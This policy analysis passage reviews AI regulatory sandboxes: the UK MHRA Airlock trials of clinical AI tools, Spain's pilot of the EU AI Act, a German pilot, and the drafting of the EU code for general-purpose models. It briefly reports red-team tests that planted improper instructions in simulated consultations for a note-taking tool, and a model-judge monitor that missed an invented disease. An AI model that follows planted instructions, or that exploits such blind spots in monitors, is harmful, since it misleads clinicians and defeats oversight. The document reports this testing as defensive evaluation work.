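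The MHRA's summary calls this a pattern of over-reliance at one site, but the detailed account describes an interim result that may suggest a susceptibility to over-reliance. The four Glasgow readers were trainees who worked irregular hours, including nights. The four Leeds readers all worked office hours, and three had more than ten years' experience. The data can't separate the effects of inexperience and tiredness, and a single reader could have produced the trend. Trainees might also agree more often with a good AI as they get better at reading X-rays. The test does show that a dashboard can detect a change in how people use an AI product, which is useful even when the cause is unclear.

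Philips worked on a tool that summarises radiology reports. The company used a language model to generate 4,000 synthetic reports, then tested whether a second model could judge the quality of summaries in place of a doctor. Two radiologists reviewed the second model's scores for 70 summaries. They agreed with its accuracy scores in 105 of 140 assessments, and with its completeness scores in 91.

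The judge tended to give high marks, and it scored summaries higher when they recommended further action, even if the radiologists thought the recommendation inappropriate. When a summary left something out, the judge marked it down as poorly supported by the report, while the radiologists marked it down as incomplete. The radiologists' scores were also an unreliable standard. In a separate exercise with 20 pairs of real and synthetic reports, there was almost no significant correlation between the two radiologists' scores, and the one exception was negative.

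OncoFlow extracted facts from cancer patients' records and matched them to treatment guidelines. Language models did this far better than older rule-based software, with up to 90% accuracy in extraction, but their reasoning is harder to explain. In a survey of 16 clinicians, 12 rated it extremely important to understand how the AI had reached its answer.

### What the regulator did not check

The companies ran these tests themselves. The MHRA did not review their technical files, some of which did not exist yet because the products were at an early stage. It also had no access to the test datasets, so it could not verify that the datasets met the legal definition of appropriate clinical data. The MHRA defends both choices by saying that the pilot was meant to find problems rather than approve products. That is a fair defence, but the figures are still weaker evidence than an inspection would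 have produced.

The workshops had no structured method of analysis, and the MHRA describes their findings as exploratory. For each problem, officials identified 30 to 40 relevant documents but read only five to ten in depth, so one of the other documents may address an apparent gap in the rules. Time was short throughout, and Philips never assessed whether its tool's summaries were clinically accurate.

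Given these limits, it is odd that the MHRA assigned high confidence to insights supported by both company tests and workshop discussions. The companies presented their work at the workshops, so the two sources were not fully independent, and officials had not checked the data behind either.

The MHRA commissioned the University of Nottingham to evaluate the pilot. The evaluators held 29 interview sessions with 25 people, observed meetings and read programme documents. Participants found the process open and collaborative but too short, and some would have taken on more ambitious projects with more time. They also valued the publicity and legitimacy of taking part. A company might join for those reasons alone, so a regulator that describes its volunteers as committed to safety may be wrong. The evaluation covers how people experienced the pilot, and does not test whether the recommendations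 were right or would make patients safer.

### The second phase

A second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026, with seven technologies chosen from 51 applications. Micro and small firms submitted 76% of the applications and large companies 8%. The participants again included one very large organisation, NHS England. The MHRA published its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* in June 2026. Only three of the seven products went through virtual or real-world tests, and the other four featured only in workshops.

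Several participants looked at what happens when a product does more than its maker intended. A manufacturer's statement of intended purpose helps to determine whether UK law treats software as a medical device and how strictly it regulates it. TORTUS, which listens to consultations and drafts the clinician's notes, is in Class I, the lowest risk class, so its maker can certify it without an outside assessor. The company looked for statements in the notes that had no basis in the conversation and could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. An example would be a statement that a patient had never worked with asbestos when nobody had said so.

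The company tried two safeguards. One checks each statement in a note against the transcript and removes or rewrites unsupported ones. The other filters out improper instructions that users type in. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), which collects the participants' own accounts, gives the share of notes with at least one such statement:

| Safeguards in use | Simulated consultations with planted instructions | Real consultations |
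|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 39% |
| Instruction filter only | 42% | 30% |
| Statement checker only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The 39% figure makes the problem sound worse than it is, since on average only 2.9% of the text in a real note was at fault. Another AI model, GPT-5.2, judged which text was at fault. The filter helped in the simulations, where testers had planted an improper instruction in every consultation, but it had no significant effect on the share of text at fault in real use, because clinicians rarely try to trick their note-taking software.

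Numan, a digital health company, brought a coaching chatbot for people on a weight-loss programme. The company regards it as a wellbeing product, not a medical device. Workshop participants thought general diet advice fell outside medical regulation, but their view of the chatbot changed as Numan described possible additions, such as a memory of past conversations and explanations of a user's own blood tests. Each addition might be low-risk alone, but together they made the chatbot look like a medical device. Participants gave weight to disclaimers when they discussed intended purpose in the abstract, but cared much more about what the product did when they considered a concrete example.

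Another group of projects dealt with updates. A predetermined change control plan lists the changes a manufacturer expects to make to a device and the tests each change must pass, so that the manufacturer does not need a new assessment every time. NHS England tried this with a tool that summarises patients' hospital notes. It replaced the underlying model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and compared the results on synthetic notes. The new summaries were more complete and concise, but less readable. In a separate test, a one-paragraph change to the instructions measurably shifted the scores.

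The MHRA concluded that a change's technical type is not enough to judge how significant it is. Replacing a model with a closely related one may matter little, while removing a clinician's final check may matter a great deal even though the software stays the same.

### Where the recommendations went

The pilot produced 40 recommendations and the second phase another 31. Many propose that the MHRA write guidance, and it is hard to find any that has clearly become a rule. The recommendations mainly go to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA launched in September 2025 to advise on a new framework. The MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026) states that the Airlock contributed directly to the Commission's evidence. But the Commission had not published its own recommendations when the MHRA updated its second report in July 2026, so it was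 too early to say which findings the Commission had accepted.

Based on the pilot, the MHRA recommended in 2025 guidance on monitoring products after launch and more use of its incident-reporting schemes. The second report, a year later, again recommended work on both. Woodnewton, the research agency that evaluated the second phase, found that participants most consistently raised the need for clearer guidance and policy change. The Airlock now has £1.2 million a year until 2029, and the MHRA has made turning findings into guidance a priority for that period.

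The closest thing to a legal result is a set of draft regulations that allow change control plans for some devices. The draft appeared while the MHRA was still preparing the second report, so the published recommendation to create such provisions can't have prompted it, although officials may have shared what they were learning earlier.

The draft also leaves out Class I devices and general diagnostic tests. That excludes all three products that went beyond a workshop to full testing: TORTUS, the cancer test PANProfiler, and the NHS England tool, which NHS England intends to self-certify as Class I. So even within medicine, officials will have to apply the lessons to kinds of product other than those tested.

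### The model underneath

Philips and NHS England are far larger than the other participants, but like the start-ups, they built on models made by other companies. Philips used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, NHS England used later versions of Claude, and OncoFlow got its best results with models from DeepSeek and Mistral. These participants could test their own products, including the instructions, retrieval, safeguards and final output, but not how the underlying models had been trained. Adding more multinationals like Philips would therefore not have made the cohort more like a group of frontier developers.

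The dependence caused practical problems. Philips built its test on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of American hospital records. The MHRA reports that the same records were in the training data of Claude Sonnet 3.5. It is good practice to keep test data separate from training data, because a model may do better on material it has already seen. Philips could have chosen other records, but a company can be sure of avoiding an overlap only if the model's developer discloses the training data.

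Developers also change and retire models on their own schedule, and the companies that build on them have to follow. NHS England planned for this, and before switching between two versions of Claude, it compared them on paper. It rated the difference in their training as low because the same developer had used the same general approach. It could check that rating only by looking at the summaries. If the newer model had become better at, say, finding flaws in software, a test on hospital notes would not have revealed it.

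Downloadable models such as DeepSeek's somewhat reduce a company's dependence on the developer. The company can keep an old version running and adjust it. OncoFlow also used tools that estimate which words in a record influenced an answer. But a company cannot tell from the finished model what data went into it or which dangerous abilities its developer tested for.

A pilot of this kind can therefore compare one model with another in a particular use, but it cannot vary how a frontier developer trains a model, tests it before release or secures it against theft. Rules for frontier developers usually address these activities. Regulators who want evidence on them need access to the developers, as in the outside testing of frontier models.

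The pilot can still inform rules for frontier developers, because it shows what their customers need from them. A hospital supplier that must keep its test data separate from a model's training data needs to know what the training data contains, and one that must validate every update needs notice before a model is changed or withdrawn. The Airlock provides decent evidence of these needs, but none on what meeting them would cost a frontier developer or whether disclosure would create new risks.

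### Lessons about AI and lessons about medicine

The findings on AI judges are the most likely to carry over, because they concern the behaviour of language models and not the kind of company that uses them. NHS England tested its monitoring by adding an invented disease to its synthetic notes, and the monitoring did not detect it. The model that wrote the summaries inferred the unfamiliar word's meaning from context, and the model that judged them had the same gap in its knowledge. The scores dropped only after the team removed the symptoms and other context from the notes. A frontier developer that uses one model to check another could have the same problem.

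A frontier developer would also have more ways to deal with this problem, such as training a judge on different data or examining the models' inner workings. NHS England had not yet calibrated its judge against human ratings, and Philips's judge needed clearer definitions. Their results are a good reason to require evidence that an AI judge works, but we can't reliably estimate from them how well the best judges can work.

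TORTUS and Numan showed that stating a generative model's intended purpose in a label or disclaimer does little to limit what it does, and this should hold for frontier models too. The remedy, checking the output against a source, is harder to transfer. The maker of a note-taking tool can check each sentence against a transcript, but a general-purpose model often has no such record. SmartGuideline's success similarly depended on official guidelines that contain the right answers, and most questions people ask a chatbot have no equivalent source.

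Monitoring duties raise the question of who must act when a dashboard shows a problem, both in hospitals and well beyond them. In the pilot's workshops, manufacturers and hospitals each complained that the other did not engage. A frontier developer and the companies that build on its models could easily have the same difficulty. But medicine already has professionals who review each output, a public scheme for reporting faulty devices and a regulator that can follow up, so a rule that relies on these would need substitutes in other fields.

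Octopath, another participant in the second phase, raised a problem familiar to frontier developers: agreement with experts is no longer a good measure of an AI's accuracy if the AI is better than the experts. Its software found 32% more dividing cells in tissue samples than pathologists did, and chemical staining suggested that many of the extra finds were real. In pathology, staining and patients' later survival offer an independent check. Whether a frontier developer has an equivalent depends on the task. A computer can verify a mathematical proof, but there is no comparable check for policy advice.

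The result for TORTUS's instruction filter should not carry over to frontier developers. The filter made little difference in the trial because the users were clinicians with no reason to attack the system. A public chatbot has millions of users, some of whom will try to misuse it, so a regulator would be making a serious mistake if it dropped such filters from the rules because of this trial.

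## Spain's trial of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

Between April 2025 and June 2026, Spain took a group of AI products through the duties that the EU's AI Act sets for high-risk AI systems, meaning systems for a listed sensitive use, such as hiring or medical devices. Those duties did not yet bind anyone, so this was a pilot of new rules, whereas the MHRA looked for gaps in existing ones. Several of the duties have counterparts in the Act's rules for frontier developers.

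### What the Act asks of national sandboxes

Companies join an AI Act sandbox voluntarily. The national authority agrees a plan with the company, oversees the work, explains what the law requires and writes an exit report, which can count in the company's favour when someone later assesses the finished product. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no fines under the Act, though it remains liable for damage to others. Small firms get priority and normally pay nothing.

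Few countries were ready for the original deadline of 2 August 2026. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, cites an August 2025 count in which only Spain had a sandbox running. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they would, and sixteen had not announced any plans.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley reports in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It moved the sandbox deadline back a year, to 2 August 2027, and postponed the duties that Spain had been trying out. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, those duties will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028.

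The Omnibus also allows the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, to open a sandbox at EU level. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that small firms, start-ups and slightly larger "small mid-caps" will have priority there too. The AI Office supervises the most capable general-purpose models, so the regulator of frontier developers would also have to give small firms priority.

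### Twelve systems from 44 applications

Spain set the terms of its sandbox in November 2023 with a royal decree, the economy ministry's *Real Decreto 817/2023* (2023). The EU was still negotiating the Act, so the decree used a 2022 draft from the Council, which represents the member states, as its reference text. The EU had adopted the final law by December 2024, when Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service (2024) invited applications from organisations of all sizes.

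The ministry received 44 applications. Its digital and AI department, the Secretaría de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial (2025), set aside two duplicates and one from a body that was not a provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system and puts its name on it. Officials scored the rest on innovation, social impact, transparency and other criteria. Being a start-up or small firm counted in an applicant's favour. They chose up to two of the best applications from each sector, and added one more medical system because different EU rules govern diagnostic tests.

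| Sector | Provider | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Essential services | Dedomena | Scores people's credit from their bank transactions |
| Essential services | A Galician technology foundation | Processes transcripts of emergency calls |
| Biometrics | Veridas | Checks buyers' ages at vending machines |
| Biometrics | Herta Security | Recognises faces in crowds |
| Employment | Adevinta Jobs | Ranks applicants on the job site InfoJobs |
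| Employment | Shakers | Matches freelancers with projects |
| Critical infrastructure | Imotion Analytics | Watches transport sites for incidents |
| Critical infrastructure | Loradix | Protects data links to the electricity grid |
| Machinery | Airbus Operations | Answers operators' questions about written instructions |
| Medical products | Bitbrain | Helps to treat sleep problems at home |
| Medical products | Tucuvi | Phones patients to monitor their condition |
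| Medical products | Made of Genes | Estimates the risk of metabolic disease |

The selection favoured variety over quality. The final decision, *Resolución de la Secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), shows that Shakers got in with 54 points, while the Galician health service missed out with 67 because two other medical applicants had scored higher. This is a sensible way to find where the Act's wording causes trouble in different fields. But with only one to three systems per sector, nobody can tell whether a result reflects the sector or the particular company. None of the five applicants in education, migration and justice got in, so the trial provides no evidence on those uses.

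The number of small applicants is unclear. The ministry's closing note, *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026), attributes the 44 applications to 18 small firms, six start-ups and one French company. That makes 25 organisations, but the official lists name 41, including Banco de Sabadell, a large bank, and public bodies that fit none of these categories. *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025), published in April, gave the same figures for the organisations the ministry expected at the first meeting, so the closing note probably applies them to the applications by mistake. A second version of the closing note, with the same date, omits the breakdown.

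The lists don't give the applicants' sizes, so the applicants can't be reliably divided into small firms, start-ups and large companies. Most of the twelve winners are fairly obscure technology companies, but Airbus Operations and Adevinta Jobs belong to multinationals. Like the UK schemes, this trial was not limited to small firms.

### Training, adaptation and a mild form of verification

The call set out three phases over about a year. The companies first received training and advice on the Act's requirements. They then identified the changes their systems needed and made them. In the last phase, each system was checked for compliance.

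Before a company can sell a high-risk system, the Act requires a conformity assessment, in which the provider or an outside body checks the system against the Act's requirements. The Spanish companies went through simulated assessments. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, says in *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025) that these covered paperwork and governance, such as risk records, data traceability and human oversight, as well as technical performance, including error rates and demographic bias.

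The check was less demanding than an outside audit. The decree defines it as a self-assessment by the provider, with no legal effect outside the sandbox. One version of the ministry's closing note calls the last phase "verification" of compliance with the Act, while the other calls it "support" for compliance, which fits the decree better.

Eleven of the twelve systems completed the trial. The ministry did not name the one that dropped out or explain why it left. Its exit could be the trial's most useful result if the company found a requirement impossible to meet, but it has no bearing on the Act if the company ran out of money, as one did in the MHRA's pilot.

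### Sixteen guides, and what the trial changed in them

The main product of the sandbox is a set of 16 guides, which AESIA published in December 2025. Two introduce the Act, thirteen cover particular requirements, and the last is a set of checklists. The guides are not binding and are meant to help companies until the EU approves common technical standards.

One of the guides covers human oversight, a duty the Act divides between two parties. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The introductory guide, AESIA (2025), refers both parties to the same guide, number 6, which makes sense because neither can ensure oversight alone.

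The guides use a smart insulin pump as one of their running examples. It tracks a patient's blood sugar and other measurements, predicts the trend, delivers insulin automatically and sends alarms to the patient and the doctor. For the pump, the duty means that the manufacturer must build an alarm that a doctor can understand and act on, and that the hospital, as the deployer, must make sure a trained doctor receives it. A later change to the pump may count as a "substantial modification" if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance with this duty.

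It is much harder to find out what the trial changed. Officials had drafted the guides before the companies joined, and the decree allowed participants to suggest improvements. AESIA credits the companies, technical consultants, other authorities and a group of 40 expert advisers with helping to develop the published text. But neither its introductory guide nor its announcement identifies any change to the advice on human oversight or any other requirement, so a reader can't tell what the officials learned from the companies.

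Some of the text seems to have changed little. The introductory guide still describes its definitions as a reference "throughout the execution of the sandbox", which seems written for the participants. Its five worked examples are hypothetical, and none describes a participant's product. The guide is dated 10 December 2025, six months before the sandbox closed, so any lessons from those months would have to go into a later edition. AESIA has promised to update the guides to reflect the Omnibus.

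The guides may still be good advice. AESIA reports that they helped participants prepare for the law and improve their internal quality and safety systems. But AESIA published the guides, so this is its opinion of its own work. A regulator who wants to cite them as evidence would need to see the drafts, the final versions and the reasons for each change.

### No figures on cost or harm

According to AESIA, one aim of the sandbox was to allow an assessment of the real impact of the Act's obligations. The official announcements don't report any such assessment, or give the hours or money companies spent, the error rates they measured, or the number of faults they found and fixed. The only financial figure, given in one version of the closing note, is the roughly 4.3 million euros of public money the project received. That is about 360,000 euros per admitted system, but it is the cost of running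 the sandbox, not of complying with the Act.

Founders worried about the cost to companies from the start. In Sifted's *Spain fires the starting gun for its AI sandbox* (2023), the chief executive of Shakers said that with some financial support the company could hire another person to handle the paperwork. Shakers later took part in the trial, so it presumably knows how much work was involved. Publishing the amount of work, even as a range across the companies, would have helped to check the forecasts that estimates of the Act's cost still depend on.

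Carme Artigas, then the minister responsible for AI, ruled out subsidies and told Sifted that a company that could not spare people and time "shouldn't take part in the sandbox". This excludes the companies that would find it hardest to comply with the Act, though it may be fair to taxpayers. The founder of TalentFY, a recruitment start-up with eight employees and no lawyers, expected to struggle, and the company is not listed among the applicants.

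Even complete figures would provide little evidence about harm, because the organisers did not set up a comparison group of similar companies that did not receive the free training and expert advice.

### Two medical companies in Germany

Germany ran a smaller exercise to prepare for its own sandbox. In May 2025 the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates networks such as electricity and telecommunications, started a seven-month simulation with the federal data protection commissioner and the digital ministry of the state of Hesse. ZEVEDI, a network of universities in Hesse, published the final report, *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project*, in April 2026.

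Two medical device companies took part for about five months. Both products were at an early stage and neither company had test data it could legally use, so no technical testing took place. Most of the work concerned overlaps between the AI Act, the EU's medical device rules and its data protection law. The authorities gave each company an exit report with recommendations and a roadmap.

The companies mainly wanted to know what the regulators expected of them, and they worried about confidentiality. The report advises companies to bring a product that is advanced enough to test but can still change, along with usable data and competent staff who have time for the project. It also suggests admitting only companies with a legal question that many others share and that a lawyer could not simply answer. This criterion is much better for regulatory learning than the FCA's, which is a general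 need for help.

The pilot's findings for authorities are mostly about organisation. Authorities need staff who understand AI, good contacts with other regulators, clear selection criteria and a way to publish general lessons without revealing trade secrets. The pilot left open how these lessons would reach lawmakers. The findings are reasonable, but the pilot involved only two companies and no tests, so it gives them little support. An experienced official might have written much of the list without it.

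The report's most relevant point for frontier developers is its brief comment that many of a sandbox's aims, regulatory learning in particular, may also require projects from "larger, experienced market participants". The German authorities thus saw that they might not learn enough from small firms, even though they must by law put small firms first.

### Could a frontier model have entered?

The Spanish decree let frontier developers apply to the sandbox, which was open to high-risk systems, general-purpose systems and foundation models. The decree describes foundation models as models trained on large amounts of unlabelled data that people can adapt to many tasks. It gave officials separate criteria for each type of system. They were to judge a general-purpose system partly by its potential to become a high-risk one, and a foundation model partly by how widely people could use it and its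 impact on the economy and society. A foreign developer needed only a permanent establishment in Spain or a partner based there.

The call for applications a year later was narrower and accepted only high-risk systems. Officials rejected nine applications because the paperwork did not show that the system was high-risk. The names of two of the products, CapibaraGPT and GPTADVISOR, suggest language models, but the decision does not describe the products. No developer took part with a general-purpose or foundation model as such.

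One such model, Google's Gemini, did enter the trial as a component of the Airbus assistant, which uses it to answer questions from a document of operating instructions that the user selects. Airbus was the participant and Google only supplied the model, as Anthropic did for Philips and NHS England in the MHRA's trials.

The Act also makes it awkward to bring a model alone into a sandbox, because its definition, which Marcelin quotes, offers sandboxes to providers of AI *systems*. AESIA's introductory guide gives GPT-4 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system built on one. A frontier developer could bring a chatbot to a national sandbox, but the Act's special duties for the most capable models concern the model the chatbot is built on.

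### Duties tied to use and duties tied to capability

The case for applying Spain's lessons to frontier developers is strongest where the rules for high-risk systems and for frontier models use the same terms. Both providers of high-risk systems and providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, must report serious incidents. Under AESIA's guide, an incident is serious if the AI system "directly or indirectly" caused harm such as a death, serious harm to someone's health, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If a trial with small firms showed how indirect a cause can be and still count, frontier developers could use that finding.

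The guide's example, an insulin pump that delivers the wrong dose, is easier than the cases frontier developers will face. If criminals use a model to write software that shuts down a power station, the model has worked exactly as it was asked to, and it is unclear from the pump example whether that is an incident of the AI system.

A frontier developer that sells its own hiring tool is the provider of a high-risk system, so the Spanish guides apply to it as they do to Shakers. Its size and the power of its model may change how it complies, but its duties are the same.

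Most rules written for frontier developers have a different trigger, which makes the trial's lessons difficult to transfer. According to the decree, the Commission's proposal regulated high-risk applications of AI and not the technology itself. Lawmakers later added a chapter on general-purpose models. The Act now regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) summarises.

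Another of AESIA's examples shows how much the duties for a system depend on its purpose. A camera system that recognises employees to record their working hours is high-risk, but it is not if the employer uses biometric checks only to confirm people's identity at the door, even though the technology may be nearly identical. By contrast, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk under the guide if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold a developer can cross before anyone has used the model.

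This changes what a company has to do. Veridas can start from the purpose of its age checker, list the ways the checker might fail, such as letting a child buy tobacco or turning away an adult, and measure how often each happens. The developer of a general-purpose model has to start from what the model can do, including things nobody intends, and look for dangerous abilities by trying to bring them out. The EU's Code of Practice for such models sets out how to do this, but nobody in the Spanish sandbox practised it.

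The same problem affects human oversight. A recruiter can overrule a ranking of job applicants on InfoJobs, and an official can check whether the recruiter has the training and authority to do so. The developer of a general-purpose model that millions of people use for their own purposes can't assign a trained person to review each answer. It needs other safeguards, such as refusals and automated monitoring, and advice on training recruiters won't help it choose between them.

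The regulators also differ. AESIA and the ministry worked through the requirements with the twelve providers, but the AI Office will supervise frontier models and examine how their developers test them. The Office may have learned something second-hand from the Spanish officials, since it took part in the closing event and, according to the ministry's announcement, was due to join the first meeting.

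## EU consultations, from the 2019 checklist to the code for general-purpose models

The Spanish trial covered twelve systems, while the EU has consulted hundreds of organisations at a time on AI. It held separate workshops for frontier developers when it drafted its newest rules. Judging by these consultations, small firms' experience seems to have had very little influence on the EU's rules for frontier developers.

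### The 2019 checklist

In 2018 the European Commission set up a group of 52 experts to advise it on AI. The following year the group published ethics guidelines and a draft checklist for organisations to assess their own systems. The checklist pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Registered participants filled in an online survey, selected organisations gave in-depth interviews, and others shared good practice through the Commission's European AI Alliance forum.

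The Commission called this a pilot, but it was close to a consultation. In its account, the Commission doesn't report how many participants had worked through the checklist on a real product before they answered.

The experts issued a revised list in 2020, with a prototype web tool to guide people through it. The Commission reports that the feedback showed how an organisation could put the list into practice and where the list needed tailoring to particular uses. The Commission doesn't identify any question that the experts reworded, added or dropped. It also doesn't say how many small firms took part, so there is no way to tell whether they found the checklist harder to use than large companies did.

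The checklist had no legal force, but it influenced the AI Act. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposed Act, traces the proposal back through a 2020 White Paper on AI regulation and the checklist to the guidelines. The Act's requirements on transparency, human oversight and robustness address many of the same topics as the checklist.

### From the White Paper to the AI Act

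More than 1,250 stakeholders commented on the White Paper. Businesses and industry bodies sent 29% of the submissions, and 83 came from small and medium-sized firms, according to Ireland's Department of Enterprise. Those 83 were about 7% of all submissions and slightly under a quarter of those from business. The Commission later published an outline of its plans and received more than 130 further comments.

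The impact assessment compares what small and large companies wrote about costs in their position papers. At least 14% of small firms and 13% of large ones raised compliance costs, and at least 10% and 9%, respectively, mentioned paperwork. These similar shares are not enough to conclude that company size makes no difference to how burdensome a rule is. Only 83 submissions came from small firms, so a gap of one percentage point is less than one firm. More than three quarters of companies did not explicitly mention costs, but they may still expect them to be high.

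The Commission used a model, rather than these comments, to estimate what the Act would cost. The model multiplies standard times for each task by average wages, for an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. The result, calculated for an average product rather than measured at any company, was €6,000 to €7,000 per high-risk system, before the cost of any outside assessment.

Concern for small firms did shape parts of the proposal. The Commission limited the main duties to high-risk uses, partly so that most small firms would have no new obligations. The proposal also required bodies that certify high-risk systems to consider a firm's size when setting fees. It provided for regulatory sandboxes too, and the impact assessment supports them by citing the 15% rise in capital that Cornelli and colleagues found in the FCA's sandbox. The Commission was thus using evidence about small fintechs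 to predict benefits for firms of similar size in a different industry, AI.

All of these provisions reduce the law's burden on small firms, and a regulator does not need to apply them to frontier developers. But the Commission refused to give small firms different duties. It argued that software spreads so easily that a small company can affect millions of people, and that exempting small firms from the rules for high-risk uses could undermine trust in AI.

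Small Business Standards, which speaks for small firms on technical standards, objected in its *SBS reply to the Artificial Intelligence Act consultation* (2021) that its members could not absorb the cost of certification. It also wanted small firms to be represented in proportion to their market share.

### A different route for general-purpose models

None of these exercises covered the duties frontier developers now have, because they all ended before lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models.

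The Act sets out the new duties only in broad terms. Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage codes of practice that fill in the details, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains. This helps when technology changes quickly, because the AI Office can update a code without reopening the law. It plans to review this one at least every two years. But there was little time to test anything first. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, the code was due nine months later, and the duties applied from 2 August 2025.

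The European Commission describes the code as voluntary. Companies that follow it have a straightforward way to show that they comply with the Act, while those that do not sign have to show this by other means.

### How the code was drafted

In the summer of 2024, the AI Office invited model developers, companies that build on their models, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups to apply to take part. It checked that applicants were eligible but let participants choose their working groups. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September, by which time the AI Office had received almost 430 submissions to a first consultation.

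One of the four working groups dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with how to identify and assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should govern it. Thirteen independent experts led the work and wrote the text. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical measures.

The first draft appeared in November 2024 and the third in March 2025. The final code followed on 10 July 2025, about two months late. In all, the experts received more than 1,600 written submissions and held 40 workshops, and the number of participants grew to over 1,400.

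Developers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops where they could discuss the drafts directly with the chairs. In the UK and Spanish sandboxes, by contrast, frontier developers were suppliers at most. The workshops let the companies that the strictest rules would cover explain what they already did and which measures they thought unworkable, so the drafters did not need to guess from the experience of start-ups.

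*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), a response from ACT, the App Association, uses the AI Office's standard form, which shows what the experts asked for. Respondents rated each measure on a four-point scale, from removing it altogether to leaving it nearly as it was. They could explain their answer in up to 2,000 characters and propose a way to measure success. Model developers also got factual questions, such as which information they already recorded for their own purposes and which would cost them most to provide. These factual questions are the most useful because a regulator could later check the answers against a company's records.

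The form asked respondents what kind of stakeholder they were, but not how large. A start-up with one modest language model and a company like Google could both tick the box for model providers. The AI Office could easily have asked about size, as it did in another consultation, where the Society of Audiovisual Authors had to choose from four size bands. Without this information, the experts could compare small and large developers only by looking up each respondent.

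The AI Office also promised to keep the responses confidential. This may have encouraged companies to be frank, but it prevents outsiders from tracing a change in the text to the comments that prompted it. AESIA's guides have the same weakness.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) did not include the requested measures of success, and its drafters warned participants not to expect any in the final version. They strengthened the reporting commitments instead. Omitting the measures was probably realistic, since nobody has a good way to measure how much a safety rule reduces the chance of a rare disaster. But it leaves the AI Office without an agreed standard for deciding whether the code has worked.

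### Two levels of duty

The final code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. Under them, a provider fills in a standard form about its model and adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of models with systemic risk.

This split was already clear in the third draft, which had 2 commitments for all providers and another 16 for those with the most advanced models. The final safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, reduces the 16 to 10. In outline, a developer has to do the following:

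1. Write a framework that explains how it will assess and manage systemic risks, and what level of risk it will accept.
2. Identify the risks of each model. It must always consider help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people.
3. Analyse those risks, including by testing whether the model has dangerous abilities.
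4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, and add safeguards or hold the model back if they are not.
5. Protect the model against misuse and theft.
6. Send the AI Office a report on the model before release, and report serious incidents afterwards.

Most small firms that work with AI have never done anything like this. A company that builds a scheduling app on someone else's model may have useful views on what the model's developer should disclose, because it needs that information. Its views on how to protect a frontier model from spies are much less useful. Participants could comment on either topic, so a count of comments for or against a measure would mix the more useful views with the less useful ones.

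### The app makers' complaint

In November 2024 ACT, a trade group for app makers, asked for ready-made templates and for duties that varied with a company's size and a model's risk. After the third draft of the code, it complained that small firms were still "effectively held to the same standards as major developers".

Its main example came from the safety section of the third draft, which required a developer's tests of its model to be about as rigorous as research in leading scientific journals or at major machine learning conferences. A small firm that lacked the money or expertise could do less, but only if it notified the AI Office and agreed an alternative. ACT objected that small firms might not have the lawyers to negotiate this, that the draft gave no examples of an acceptable alternative, and that the results would be unpredictable. It wanted tiers based on size, practical templates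 and fixed deadlines for the AI Office.

This measure applied only to models with systemic risk, which weakens the complaint. A typical app maker builds on another company's model, so it would not have had to meet the standard. The standard mattered only for small firms that train frontier models themselves, and there is good reason to keep it high for them. If a model can help someone attack a power grid, a poor test of it is just as dangerous when the developer has fifty employees. ACT's points about procedure were stronger, because examples and deadlines would help small developers without lowering the safety standard.

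The introduction to the final code's safety chapter allows small firms and slightly larger ones to comply in simpler ways, and these firms may also be exempt from some of the reporting. But the code does not create the size tiers that ACT wanted, and whether a firm has to follow the chapter still depends mainly on what its model can do.

ACT got more of what it wanted on paperwork. The third draft introduced a standard documentation form four months after ACT had asked for templates. ACT's later statement that the draft lacked templates was therefore not quite right, although the form does not cover safety tests. Outsiders cannot tell whether ACT's request led to the form, since other participants may well have asked for the same thing.

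### Who signed, and what has happened since

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. The same page had listed 28 in April. By September, eight names, most of them little known, had been removed and one had been added, without explanation.

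The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies apply the safety chapter, which is the hardest part of the code. Several signatories are small developers whose models probably fall well below the computing threshold for systemic risk, so they can sign the whole code without having to apply that chapter.

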